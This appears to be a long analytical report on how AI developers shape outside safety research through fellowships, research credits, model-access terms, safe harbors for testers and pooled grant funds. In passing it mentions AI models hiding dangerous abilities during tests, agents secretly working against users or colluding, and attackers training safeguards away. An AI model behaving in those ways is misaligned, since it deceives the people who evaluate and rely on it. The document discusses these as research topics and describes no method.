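Companies also influence projects in fellowships run by other organizations. MATS Research is a nonprofit that trains people to work on AI safety and matches them with mentors from companies and independent groups. Its fall 2026 program lasted ten weeks and, according to MATS, gave fellows $5,000 a month, another $8,000 a month for computing, and housing, meals and travel. For early 2027, MATS raised the stipend to $6,400 a month and the computing budget on technical tracks to as much as $16,000 a month. Anthropic's stipend of nearly $17,000 a month is still more than two and a half times as large, although its fellows pay their own rent.

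Anthropic staff mentor together in one part of the program, and MATS's *Anthropic* explains how projects get under way:

1. Anthropic runs a pitch session at the start. Fellows may pitch ideas too.
2. Fellows have about a week to try out projects before they submit their preferences.
3. From the second week, fellows receive their assignments. The main mentor is whoever pitched the project.

Under an earlier arrangement with mentors from both Anthropic and OpenAI, fellows met their mentors weekly. MATS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream* describes the main mentor as also "the main decision-maker on key milestones." The project pitches then came from dozens of researchers, some at Redwood Research and other organizations outside the two companies.

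OpenAI's staff now have their own part of the program. MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team* says that most fellows will work on projects within a mentor's ongoing research. The examples include a system that approves or denies a coding agent's requests for extra permissions, safety tests built with data from OpenAI's live products, and "more conceptual work," for instance on AI and the concentration of power.

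Through MATS, a company can choose a research problem without paying the person who works on it, because MATS supplies the stipend and the company supplies the mentor's time. Nine of the eleven Anthropic mentors in MATS are also among the fifteen that Anthropic named for its own 2026 fellows. Someone who applies to both programs hoping for different kinds of project may therefore hear similar proposals from the same researchers. MATS applicants can choose mentors from independent groups instead.

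### Mentoring compared with an open call

A mentor seems likely to steer research more strongly than a call for proposals does. Fast Grant recipients wrote their own proposals and sent OpenAI a brief email every quarter, while fellows pick from proposals that mentors wrote and may see their mentor every week. A call for interpretability research leaves hundreds of possible projects open, whereas a mentor's pitch offers one project with some details to settle.

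But a mentor can supervise a project closely without changing what the student works on. OpenAI's mentors in MATS look for applicants with "concrete overlap" with their own interests. A student who already studies how to monitor coding agents may get a lot of direction from a mentor who studies the same thing, without switching problems. This student is like Ana in the first section, who would have built her lie detector anyway.

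The claim is more convincing for newcomers. Anthropic designed its first cohort mainly for mid-career technical professionals moving into safety, and by September 2026 USC Viterbi was recommending the program to students about to graduate (*Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program*, 2026). Newcomers often have no safety problem of their own to give up. Like Clara, they add to the total effort on safety research, and the pitches they hear largely determine the first problem they work on. They also learn their methods and meet their first collaborators while working on that problem, so it is easier to stay with the topic than to start another.

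A call for proposals may still influence more people than a fellowship, because even rejected applicants have written a research plan, while rejected fellowship applicants have mostly taken technical tests and interviews. Calls can also fund longer projects, so one large grant might determine what a laboratory does for two years.

A fellow can also pitch an idea to more than one mentor, so if one finds it dull, another may like it. A grant applicant may have only one review panel to persuade, and gets no money if the panel rejects the proposal. The benefit to fellows depends on how often mentors take up fellows' own ideas. MATS allows fellows to pitch, but the option has little practical effect if nearly all of them end up on a mentor's project.

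Mentoring probably steers each newcomer more than a call for proposals would, but experienced researchers less than one would expect from the weekly meetings. A good test would compare what fellows and applicants who narrowly missed a place were studying two years later. If the fellows were still working on their mentors' topics and the others had spread across the field, that would indicate that mentoring has a strong and lasting influence.

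### Hiring as a second channel

The prospect of a job can influence a fellow's choice of project even when the mentor leaves that choice to the fellow. Anthropic says that a good applicant "would be interested in a full-time role" there, and that strong performance may indicate a good fit for one. A fellow who wants the job has a reason to choose a project that will impress the company's researchers. People who hope to apply later may choose their own projects the same way.

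Hiring also takes people out of external safety research. Fellows who join Anthropic can continue to study safety, with better access to models and more computing power, but their employer then sets their priorities and can change them. The loss to outside research is smaller than the number of hires, because some of them would never have entered the field without the fellowship.

Not all fellows join the company that trained them. Anthropic reports that it has helped "many more" to work full-time on safety at other organizations, though it gives no number. MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency and security. That figure includes jobs at companies, so it is better evidence that fellows stay in the field than that they stay independent.

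Some of the people the companies recruit later choose problems for others. Sara Price took part in MATS in 2024 and now leads alignment training at Anthropic, where she mentors in both programs. Xiangyu Qi, who had a Superalignment Fast Grant as a doctoral student at Princeton, now works at OpenAI and is one of its mentors in MATS. Qi worked on making models robust before he joined and still does, so hiring him may have brought his interests into the company as much as it led him to adopt the company's. Other OpenAI mentors came from UK AISI.

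A more serious worry is that safety fellowships supply staff for making models more capable. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, an early survey of former fellows, three people who had completed the program before winter 2023–24 said they were working on AI capabilities. Two described jobs at Anthropic involving pretraining, the stage in which a model gains most of its general ability, which one of them combined with alignment work. This number is very small and predates the growth of both programs. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which covers more than 600 alumni of safety fellowships, still lists as open questions which programs send the most people to which companies, and how many of those people would have entered AI safety anyway.

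## Research credits and model access: how tools limit the questions

Most people who study frontier models never have a mentor at the company that built the models, but they can apply for research credits. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* mentions thousands of applications each month, many times the total number of Anthropic's fellows so far. Researchers with credits choose their own questions, but they are limited to those they can answer with the access the company gives them.

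### What each kind of access allows

Credits usually pay for the use of a model through its application programming interface (API), which lets a researcher's program send the model text and receive its replies. This is black-box access, because the researcher sees only the model's inputs and outputs. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes two deeper levels. Grey-box access lets outsiders see some of the model's internal signals and fine-tune it (train it further on their own data). The deepest level adds access to the weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model responds.

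When a model refuses to answer a dangerous question, it may be unable to answer, or it may have been trained to refuse. A tester with black-box access can try other wordings, but failing to get an answer is weak evidence that the model can't give one. A tester who can fine-tune the model can train the refusals away and ask again, which gives a more reliable upper limit on what the model can do.

Some safety questions also depend on factors such as how much a researcher may use the model or whether its misuse filters are on. The table gives two examples for each kind of access.

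| Access | A question it makes possible | A question out of reach without it |
|---|---|---|
| Use through an API | Does the model refuse dangerous requests less often in Swahili than in English? | How does a closed model answer 10,000 versions of one request? |
| Fine-tuning | Does training on one bad habit make a model behave badly elsewhere? | Does a closed model lack a dangerous skill, or only refuse to show it? |
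| Raised usage limits | How common is a failure that appears once in 100,000 replies? | How do hundreds of copies of a model behave when they work at once? |
| Exemption from misuse blocks | How long do the safeguards hold against a persistent attacker? | How much could the model help someone who got past them? |
| Weights | Do a model's internal signals change when it lies? | Which internal mechanism produces a refusal? |
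| Training data | Had the model already seen a test's questions? | Which documents taught it a dangerous skill? |
| Records of real use | Which decisions do people hand over to AI? | How often do ordinary users get harmful replies? |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's credits provide API use and little else. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* directs researchers who reach usage limits to a separate request form. OpenAI lists fine-tuning among its research topics but does not say whether the credits cover it. Anthropic runs a similar credit program for scientists, and according to the program's terms, the company's own API does not offer fine-tuning. Neither company's safety credits include the weights or training data of its commercial models.

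OpenAI suggests that applicants for its research credits study how its models work "mechanistically", but the credits buy only the models' replies. Researchers can look for indirect evidence in those replies, though they need an open-weight model to trace the mechanism itself.

### The terms of the two credit programs

| | OpenAI: Researcher Access Program | Anthropic: External Researcher Access Program |
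|---|---|---|
| Size | Up to $1,000 | Unclear |
| Duration | 12 months, no extension | One project, then a new application |
| Topics | A broad list, with other ideas welcome | AI safety and alignment |
| Review | Every three months | First Monday of each month |
| Usage rules | The usual policies apply | The usual policies apply |
| Right to see or delay papers | None stated | None stated |

OpenAI accepts applications from people at universities, research nonprofits and other research organizations in countries where its API is available. Reviewers check that a proposal fits the program's "research priorities", and successful applicants wait another four to six weeks for their credits. Anthropic's process was once much simpler. In an earlier version of its program, described in *How can I access the Claude API for alignment research purposes?*, researchers emailed two or three sentences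 about their plan and could expect an answer within a few business days.

OpenAI has published two different lists of topics for its Researcher Access Program. The list on its grants site includes interpretability and robustness. The list in OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* omits both and adds economic effects, work with images and sound, and ways to make AI models easier to use. An applicant who read only the second list might conclude that OpenAI was more interested in usability than in how its models work internally.

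The usage rules are a bigger constraint, because safety researchers often need to ask a model for what the rules forbid. Anthropic's terms for scientists give no exemption to people who try to break the model's safeguards for research, and the company takes action when an organization's prompts exceed its thresholds for violations. OpenAI advises researchers who think they lost access by mistake to appeal through its help center. A researcher who studies jailbreaks can therefore receive free credits and then lose the account for running the planned experiments.

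Anthropic and OpenAI both relax their filters for some users. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* mentions verification programs for work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. The cybersecurity program covers independent research for bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws), according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards*. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives selected institutions more detailed answers on topics with both peaceful and harmful uses, but still blocks help with weapons. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to show a research purpose consistent with their institution's mission. These programs mainly help professionals use the models in their own fields. A researcher with no institution who wants to measure how well the filters work would probably not qualify for the biology programs.

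Access to models before release comes with further limits. In December 2024, OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply for early use of models including o3-mini. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) barred them from using the outputs to train another model and allowed the company to review their prompts and withdraw features without notice. The ban on training would have ruled out experiments like the one on subliminal learning, in which researchers trained a student model on a teacher's output.

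The terms on publication are fairly permissive. OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy* welcomes research papers and claims no right to approve them, although for papers about security or misuse the company "may want to take appropriate actions to protect our users." The policy doesn't say what those actions are. A 2024 copy held by ToS;DR, a site that tracks terms of service, also invited researchers to give advance notice of a paper but said this was optional.

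*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) collects the published terms of several such programs and finds no publication rules from any commercial provider. It seems to have missed OpenAI's policy, which is linked on the program page, but for Anthropic's credits it finds only the general usage policy. Without a written promise, a researcher may reasonably wonder whether a damaging paper would affect their next application.

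### Records of real use

Researchers rarely study AI products in everyday use, and the companies hold most of the data. In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups run their own studies on its usage records: a Stanford laboratory, an Oxford laboratory and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes their findings. The Stanford group reported that in over half of the conversations, people handed over consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such tasks for themselves.

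Each outside group wrote questions, Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations, and the group received categories with counts. No outsider read the conversations, and nobody could check a category against the conversations behind it, so a badly worded question could produce a misleading result. The groups practiced on a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there failed on Anthropic's data. Anthropic withheld one whole set of Oxford's results because it strongly suspected such an error.

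The agreements gave Anthropic more say over publication than the credit programs do. It could review the work for privacy problems, confidential information, errors and details that might help people break its rules, but the researchers were free to publish findings that embarrassed the company. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the company asked for some corrections to how the groups described its method.

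Anthropic also edited or removed categories covering between 3% and 4.3% of the conversations in each study, because the categories described how users had got around its safeguards. This is understandable, because publishing a working method would help others copy it, but these conversations are the most useful part of the data for a researcher who studies how safeguards fail in practice. The studies also left out business and API customers, so they provide little evidence about AI agents inside companies.

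For the pilot, Anthropic chose groups it already knew and trusted, and it found the pilot slow and expensive to run. It is inviting other researchers to register their interest, but has not yet decided whether it can expand the program.

### Tinker credits and open-weight models

The safety grants that Thinking Machines Lab announced in August 2026 are tied to the company's own products in both funding and topic. The credits are for its Tinker service, and the topic is the safety of open-weight models, two of which, Inkling and Inkling-Small, the company had recently released. A common objection to these releases is that anyone can download a model and train its safeguards away, and several of the suggested topics concern that problem.

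One research question is how to build safeguards that survive later training, whether an attacker is trying to remove them or an ordinary user weakens them by accident. Another is how to filter hazardous material out of training data without discarding harmless science. A third is whether training can improve a model's defensive cybersecurity skills more than its offensive ones. To test this, Thinking Machines Lab proposes training a model on defensive skills and measuring how much both kinds improve. Researchers would also have to check that the model hadn't learned to hide its offensive ability during tests.

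The company would benefit if such research succeeded, because it could face fewer objections when releasing models. But the list also covers research into what harm a released model enables beyond what people could already do, as well as proofs that lasting safeguards are impossible. Either could produce an argument against releasing the next model.

Fine-tuning is also the right tool for most of these questions, and few researchers could answer them with OpenAI's or Anthropic's credits. Because the weights are public, other people can repeat the experiments on different hardware, even if Thinking Machines Lab closes an account. But Tinker is of little use for studying how well a closed model's filters work or whether a chatbot harms its users.

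### What credits cost, and which models they favor

Credits usually cost a company less than their face value. If a developer spends 40 cents to provide usage that it sells for a dollar, a $1,000 award costs it $400 when the researcher uses all of it and almost nothing when the credits expire unused. The cost rises to the full $1,000 if the researcher would have bought the same usage anyway, or if the company's computers are so busy that it has to turn away a paying customer. The true cost of providing a dollar of usage probably varies between models, but adding credits to cash grants at face value exaggerates what developers spend on outside research.

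Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offers up to $50,000 in credits per project for scientific work with Claude, fifty times OpenAI's $1,000 maximum for safety and social research. The difference shows that OpenAI's limit is a choice, but the companies have different aims, so it isn't evidence that either values science over safety.

Credits also make some models cheaper to study than others. Adan and colleagues examined twelve evaluation projects that concerned African languages, institutions or users. In one, the research community Masakhane built Uhura, a test of science knowledge and truthfulness in six African languages. OpenAI provided free credits and employed several of the co-authors. The team tested Anthropic's Claude as well as two OpenAI models, so OpenAI's support did not limit it to OpenAI's products.

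The study doesn't show which models the team would have chosen without the credits. But a team with almost no budget has an incentive to leave out models whose makers give it no credits, because it would have to pay full price for them. Cost also affects the design of tests. AfroBench, which covers 64 African languages and ran partly on credits from Google Cloud and OpenAI, includes a smaller version that others can run more cheaply.

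Funding also runs out while models still need testing. None of the five projects that measured models' abilities had secured computing beyond its current work. If a company updates its model a month later, the researchers may have no credits left to check whether their results still hold.

### Testing without the company's permission

Researchers can avoid the access programs by testing a public product through an ordinary account, but they risk losing the account or being sued. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers promise good-faith testers a legal safe harbor, which protects them from lawsuits, and a technical one, which protects them from account suspension. The paper called access programs an inadequate substitute, partly because a company can favor researchers who share its values.

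*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds the conditions that testers would have to follow published rules and, in a dispute, show that they did. Developers could put the same promises in their contracts without waiting for a law. The main argument for such conditions is that a criminal can also claim to be doing research. A company that cannot suspend anyone who says "safety testing" has lost a useful defense, so it matters how quickly the company can tell researchers from criminals.

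In early 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that no major developer offered outside researchers comprehensive protection. Researchers either applied to access programs and heard nothing back or risked losing their accounts. The paper's comparison of companies used models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, so it describes older policies.

Since then the companies have adopted parts of the idea. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programs, published a standard safe harbor for AI research. Organizations that adopt it agree not to sue good-faith researchers, to exempt them from some restrictive terms of service, and to support them if a third party sues (HackerOne, 2026). The announcement lists Anthropic among HackerOne's customers but names no company that has adopted the standard. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith'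 AI research* observed that OpenAI and Anthropic generally kept tighter control over outside testing.

AI developers' policies protect some kinds of testing more than others. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public bug bounty for safety problems (OpenAI, 2026). It pays for attacks in which hidden text takes over a user's AI agent, if they work at least half the time. It does not cover jailbreaks, although OpenAI sometimes runs private programs for specific dangers such as biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* covers flaws in the company's computer systems but not adversarial testing of its models. Neither company appears to have promised general protection from both lawsuits and suspension, so a person who finds a website flaw is better protected than one who finds a way to make the model dangerous.

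### Does access only add options?

A defender of the credit programs could reply that they don't force anyone to do anything. A researcher offered $1,000 of API credits can turn them down, and one who accepts can still do everything that was possible before. This is largely right for a well-funded laboratory, which can pay to study another company's model with its own money.

A researcher with no other funding may be unable to run any experiment on a frontier model without credits. A grant of credits lets her run black-box tests of one company's models for a year. She is better off, and nobody has pressured her, but the company has largely determined which questions she can study. If she gives up a theoretical project on AI safety because the credits let her publish sooner, the credits have redirected her work.

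The African projects are a useful test because many of the teams had little money of their own. Adan and colleagues judged teams to be only partly independent if they designed their own tests but depended on outside infrastructure. Two projects reached a high level of independence. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, used a foundation grant, and a South African university team used its own computers and paid cloud services.

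This result is weaker than it looks because, as Adan and colleagues acknowledge, the link between control and independence is partly built into their definitions. They counted a foundation grant as under the researchers' control and company credits as something the provider could withdraw. They report no case in which a company blocked a paper or cut off a critic. The teams with credits designed their own tests and published freely, but they lacked access to the internals of closed models and the means to keep testing.

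Alternatives to credits can be inexpensive. Sunbird's study took about 20 hours of computing on high-end processors. The South African team had no dedicated funding and relied on volunteers to label its data. A researcher who can use open-weight models may therefore need only a small sum to work without credits, though she will learn about those models rather than the closed ones that most people use.

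The objection also fails when access is not for sale. Even a rich university cannot buy the weights of a closed commercial model or Anthropic's usage records, so the developer decides who may study them. If a company treats its access program as a reason not to protect independent testers, researchers outside the program may be worse off than they would be under a general safe harbor.

A fairer test of whether credits widen a researcher's choice compares them with cash that costs the company the same amount. In the earlier example, the choice is between $1,000 of credit for one company's API and $400 to spend on anything. A researcher who already wanted to test that company's model should take the credits, but one who wanted to look inside an open-weight model or compare several companies' models might well prefer the $400.

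## Pooled funds: separating the money from the choice of problems

Cash gives a researcher more freedom than credits, but someone still decides who gets it and for what. A company that pays into a pooled fund hands over part of that decision, and how much it hands over depends on the fund. Inviting proposals on a topic such as AI collusion is a separate decision from choosing the best ones. A company could leave the choice of proposals to others and still have a lot of influence by helping to set the topic.

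### Five stages of selection

A grant program makes its choices in roughly five stages:

1. Someone writes the topic list, which can influence even people who read it and never apply.
2. Someone chooses the reviewers. Mathematicians and engineers may rank the same proposals very differently.
3. The reviewers cut the applications to a shortlist that experts can read closely.
4. A panel or the funders themselves make the final choice.
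5. The funders decide about renewal, both for each grantee and for the program as a whole.

Three programs with AI developers among their funders divide these decisions differently.

| Stage | Alignment Project | AI Safety Fund | Multi-agent safety call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic list | UK AISI's research teams | Unclear | The partners, including Google DeepMind |
| Reviewers | Apparently UK AISI | Unclear | Unclear |
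| Shortlist | UK AISI's research staff | None in the first round, which was by invitation | No separate stage announced |
| Final choice | A selection board, after an expert panel's advice; funders may add their own scores | Presumably the Meridian Institute at first, and now the Frontier Model Forum | The partners |
| Renewal | UK AISI and its contributors | The Frontier Model Forum | Whoever funds the project; Schmidt Sciences decides yearly |

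### The Alignment Project

UK AISI opened applications for the Alignment Project on July 30, 2025, with a little over £15 million in funding, and closed them six weeks later. It wanted research on how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and how to design systems that don't attempt them.

UK AISI wrote the topic list and concentrated on areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* groups its questions by academic discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. The disciplines include complexity theory, game theory, cognitive science and cryptography. Developers' lists usually name safety techniques, such as interpretability, so an economist who reads one has to work out where economics might help.

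The list leaned towards its writers' own interests, as UK AISI acknowledged. Many of the alignment questions were about scalable oversight, especially debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge who is right. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist at the time, had contributed to the theory of debate. He had also helped establish RLHF, the training method based on human feedback, while at OpenAI and DeepMind. So even if companies have no say in a fund's topic list, the people who write it may have learned the field at those companies. UK AISI also referred applicants who wanted more ideas to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

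The Alignment Project names seven outside experts who guide its direction and research focus. One is Sydney Levine, listed as a visiting scientist at Google DeepMind, and another is Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, who joined OpenAI's board in 2024. The adviser with the closest tie to a grantee is Yoshua Bengio, who founded LawZero, a nonprofit that won one of the grants. UK AISI's reviewers had to take conflicts of interest into account, and there is no sign that Bengio took part in the decision to fund LawZero.

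#### How 800 applications became 60 projects

Applicants first submitted a short proposal, with at most 500 words to describe the problem and their solution. UK AISI staff called research sponsors judged it on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the strength of the team. A proposal had to pass on all five, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). Actionability included whether the research met the needs of industry or regulators, so meeting a company's needs could count in a proposal's favor even if no company reviewed the proposal.

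The UK AISI team received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and shortlisted 101. Each shortlisted applicant then spent three or four weeks improving its proposal with a research sponsor. Sponsors could not sit on the final panel because they might have argued for proposals they helped write. Expert reviewers assessed the full proposals, and 60 received funding.

Shortlisting, which UK AISI's own researchers ran, therefore eliminated about 700 applications, almost 95% of all those rejected. The final choice eliminated only 41. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lets each funder "review and score applications according to their own criteria" after shortlisting and before the final decisions. It is unclear whether Anthropic or any other company did so. If one did, it was choosing among proposals that UK AISI had already shortlisted.

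Contributors could also attach conditions to their money. Canada's AI safety institute gave up to $1 million specifically for Canadian research, according to CIFAR (2025), the research organization that channeled the money. Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in credits for its own cloud. Companies that applied could receive venture capital in exchange for a share of the business.

The publication terms also depended on the funder. UK AISI told applicants that it would settle any restrictions case by case, and that they should check a funder's requirements before releasing results. Grantees own what they develop but give the project a free worldwide license to use and sublicense it. The license might let a contributing company use a grantee's method, although UK AISI has not said that it plans this.

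#### What OpenAI's gift changed

OpenAI joined in February 2026, five months after applications closed. Irving had already written publicly that about 100 applications were very promising and that the fund needed £13–17 million more to support them. New contributors then added £12 million, including $7.5 million (£5.6 million) from OpenAI.

OpenAI says its money did not influence selection and only paid for more projects that reviewers had already vetted. This is believable because UK AISI wrote its topic list before OpenAI contributed, and applicants could not have adjusted their proposals to please a contributor they didn't know about. The rules do not require this much separation, which resulted from OpenAI joining late. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services backed the fund from its launch, so the same argument does not apply to them, though there is no evidence that either influenced the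 list.

If the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects, they received about £450,000 each on average. At that average, OpenAI's gift paid for about twelve projects. Given the shortage Irving described, most of those twelve would probably have gone unfunded or had to wait for money. OpenAI therefore seems to have funded a useful amount of additional research without choosing its subjects.

#### What the fund supported

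UK AISI described three projects to show the range. LawZero is building a system called Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk that it deceives people or pursues hidden aims. The system also tracks the source and trustworthiness of its web data.

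Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who study how rules and information affect the behavior of people with their own interests. They and their colleagues are applying that work to AI systems. One of their topics is memory. A developer can make an AI system forget something, which an employer cannot do with a worker, and this may offer new ways to influence its behavior.

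At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training. It is hard to predict which of many possible solutions an ordinary optimizer will reach. Theirs is designed to follow a known probability distribution, and they will test whether that lets them steer training towards safer models.

None of these projects resembles a typical company fellowship project, in which a newcomer spends a few months running experiments on an existing model. Bergemann and Morris also seem to be adding to the effort spent on safety, since they are applying established work in economics to a safety problem. LawZero is already a safety organization, so its grant more likely expanded existing work.

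#### No second round in 2026

When UK AISI announced the grants, it promised that applications for another round would open in the summer of 2026. By August, its page *The Alignment Project* said that a similar program was unlikely that year, although the institute expected to run other academic grant programs. UK AISI does not appear to have explained the change.

Meanwhile, some of the people behind the project had decided to leave. Irving and two members of the alignment team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, are among the founders of Resolution, a nonprofit for alignment research, and more of the team's researchers are joining them. If a fund depends on a small group of specialists to write its list, judge proposals and advise grantees, it is hard to run after they leave, whatever its contributors want.

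UK AISI had told unsuccessful applicants they could revise their proposals and reapply. Those waiting for the summer round may have turned to other open programs, including the developers' own.

### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund was more independent of its corporate contributors when it began than it is now. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI backed it alongside the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Meridian Institute administered it independently.

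In its first round, in April 2024, the fund held no open competition and instead invited researchers to develop ways of testing what frontier models can do and what risks they pose. Invitations combine most of the stages of selection into one, because whoever chooses the researchers also decides, more or less, which problems get money. They also save time, which may be why a new fund would start this way.

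The fund supported only research on models already deployed, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. This restriction suited the fund's purpose of independent testing and kept the work relevant to products people use, but it left unreleased models to their developers. It also ruled out much of what the Alignment Project later funded, such as a new optimizer or a theory of incentives for future systems.

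The fund opened its second round to applications in late 2024, inviting proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, tests of AI agents, and AI-generated content. In December 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced more than $5 million in grants to 11 recipients. About half of the projects concern biological threats or cyberattacks. The California Institute of Technology is developing a detector for proteins that mimic dangerous ones, and Morgan State University is comparing how people perform in cybersecurity operations with and without AI tools.

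Other grants fund work on less immediate risks. Apollo Research, a safety organization, is building monitors to catch AI agents that secretly work against their users' intentions. The monitors use only what can be observed from outside the model. A team at the University of Toronto is studying whether groups of AI agents can regulate one another through punishment. FAR.AI received money to measure the gap between the safety of language models and the strength of attacks on them, and the results could embarrass any of the four companies.

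#### When the administrator closed

The Meridian Institute announced its closure in June 2025, five months after the second call for proposals ended and six months before the grantees' names came out. The Forum refers to "a rigorous review process" but does not say who made the final choices or whether Meridian had made them before it left.

Meridian was winding down all its operations, and nothing suggests that the companies engineered the Forum's takeover of the fund. They could have looked for another independent administrator, but for a fund of this size they may have cared more about the savings from managing it in-house than about the appearance of distance. As a result, an industry body now controls money that foundations contributed to an independently administered fund.

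As of August 2026, the fund had made two rounds of grants. The Frontier Model Forum has not said how much money is left, but it plans to spend it on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks" in safety and security. The Forum decides what counts as an urgent bottleneck, so both the first and last stages of selection have moved closer to the companies. The companies' researchers may be good judges of what is holding up safety work there, but they are unlikely to see a problem as a bottleneck if no company has recognized it.

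### The multi-agent safety call

In the first section's example, Ben wanted to study how AI agents from different companies might collude but could not find funding. In June 2026, Google DeepMind announced a call for almost exactly that research, together with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, ARIA (the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency) and Google.org, Google's charitable arm. They offered up to $10 million in total but did not say how much each would pay.

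The call concerns agents that belong to different people or organizations. A shopper's agent and a shop's agent might each pass every safety test alone and still cause trouble when thousands like them bargain. The partners want realistic test environments for these groups of agents, a better understanding of how they behave, stronger systems for establishing an agent's identity and reputation, and ways to detect and stop collective harm.

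#### Whose ideas are on the list

According to the call on Schmidt Sciences' site, three papers inspired it, each from a different partner. Google DeepMind's *Distributional AGI Safety* considers the possibility that very capable AI will emerge from a network of specialized systems rather than as a single agent. An ARIA program thesis is about infrastructure that would let agents make secure contracts without an intermediary. The Cooperative AI Foundation's report describes how groups of agents can fail through collusion, conflict and instability.

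A developer's paper has therefore helped set the topics of a grant program again, as the weak-to-strong paper did for OpenAI's Fast Grants. This time the paper was one of three, and the other two came from a public agency and a charity. The call also cites work on the subject going back to 1986. Google DeepMind clearly influenced the list, but it is hard to argue that the company invented the problem or imposed it on the others.

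The details of the list may matter more than the general subject. The partners want to test and strengthen existing systems for communication between agents, and they consider replacing entrenched ones less practical. Their example is A2A, a protocol Google introduced in 2025. Researchers with a rival design would have trouble fitting it into the call. But the partners also criticize such protocols for putting usefulness ahead of security, a criticism a company would not normally make when promoting its own protocol.

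The partners exclude an unusually long list of topics, including the safety of single agents, purely philosophical or policy work, simple game-theory models with no credible link to real AI agents, and solutions that need one overseer in charge of every agent. They also exclude research on power concentration and on inequality between people with better and worse agents, which they treat as a separate agenda. That boundary is reasonable for a technical call, but a company that hopes to supply many of the world's agents might have been content to leave those subjects out anyway.

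#### Who decides on the proposals

Schmidt Sciences manages the operations, but under the rules on the Cooperative AI Foundation's site, the partners themselves consider the applications, and there is no mention of an independent panel. The partner funding a project may add its own limits or guidance, which are recorded in the award documents. The rules would allow Google DeepMind to choose the projects its money supports. Of the three programs, this one has the least formal separation between contributors and the selection of projects.

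Applicants must show "philanthropic fit", meaning that the market is unlikely to solve their problem, and the partners exclude commercial product development. These rules make it harder for a company to get cheap product research through the fund. If applied strictly, they would exclude any project that Google had good business reasons to carry out itself.

Renewal gives the funders more influence here than in the Alignment Project. Projects last one or two years, but Schmidt Sciences pays for long projects through a series of one-year gifts. Funding for each further year depends on progress towards the goals in the team's own proposal, "among other factors." A team that finds a more interesting question halfway through therefore has a reason to ask the funder before pursuing it. Schmidt Sciences can pay several years in advance if a university needs that to hire a postdoctoral researcher.

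The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* gave a deadline of August 8 and promised decisions in the fall. The partners did not appear to have announced any awards by early December 2026. The $10 million would cover ten grants of the maximum $1 million, or at least 33 in the smaller tier of up to $300,000.

### What contributors still control

A separate selection body mainly protects individual applicants. If OpenAI has no vote on a proposal, it cannot reject a researcher who has criticized it or favor one it hopes to hire. The Alignment Project offers this protection most convincingly, at least for OpenAI's share of the money.

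The hope of further money can weaken this separation even if a contributor never interferes. A fund manager who wants a company to give again next year has a reason to avoid topics that would annoy it, and may do so without being asked. The manager can resist this pressure more easily if the fund has many contributors. OpenAI provided about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money, so its departure would have hurt the project but not ended it.

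UK AISI also depends on developers for access to top models. It needs this access to test the models, and it tells potential recruits that its staff have priority access. A company unhappy with a grant could, in theory, provide less access. There is no evidence that any company has threatened this, and UK AISI regularly looks for flaws in the companies' safeguards, which suggests that it is willing to annoy them.

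Contributors also choose which funds to support. OpenAI could read the Alignment Project's topic list before it gave money, and it knew that many of the proposals were theoretical. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at the company, said the gift "complements our internal alignment work," according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*. That is a good reason to give, since it means OpenAI was paying for research it was not doing itself. But a company that disliked the list could have declined to contribute, and nobody outside would have known.

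In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic committed to provide up to £200 million in resources together for a new biosecurity laboratory in Britain, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). That is more than seven times the size of the whole Alignment Project, but "resources" may include computing or model access valued at full price, so the difference in actual cost could be much smaller. Even if the laboratory's scientists had complete freedom to choose their projects, they would all be working on biosecurity. The companies' largest influence on the balance between biosecurity and alignment would then come from their decision to fund the laboratory, and no review panel can correct that decision.

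### Do company researchers know which problems are real?

Excluding developers' staff makes a fund's decisions worse if those staff, who see their models' failures first, are the best judges of what to fund. A university reviewer might approve an elegant solution to a problem that training methods have already removed. On this view, a fund should have Google DeepMind's staff write its topics and read its proposals.

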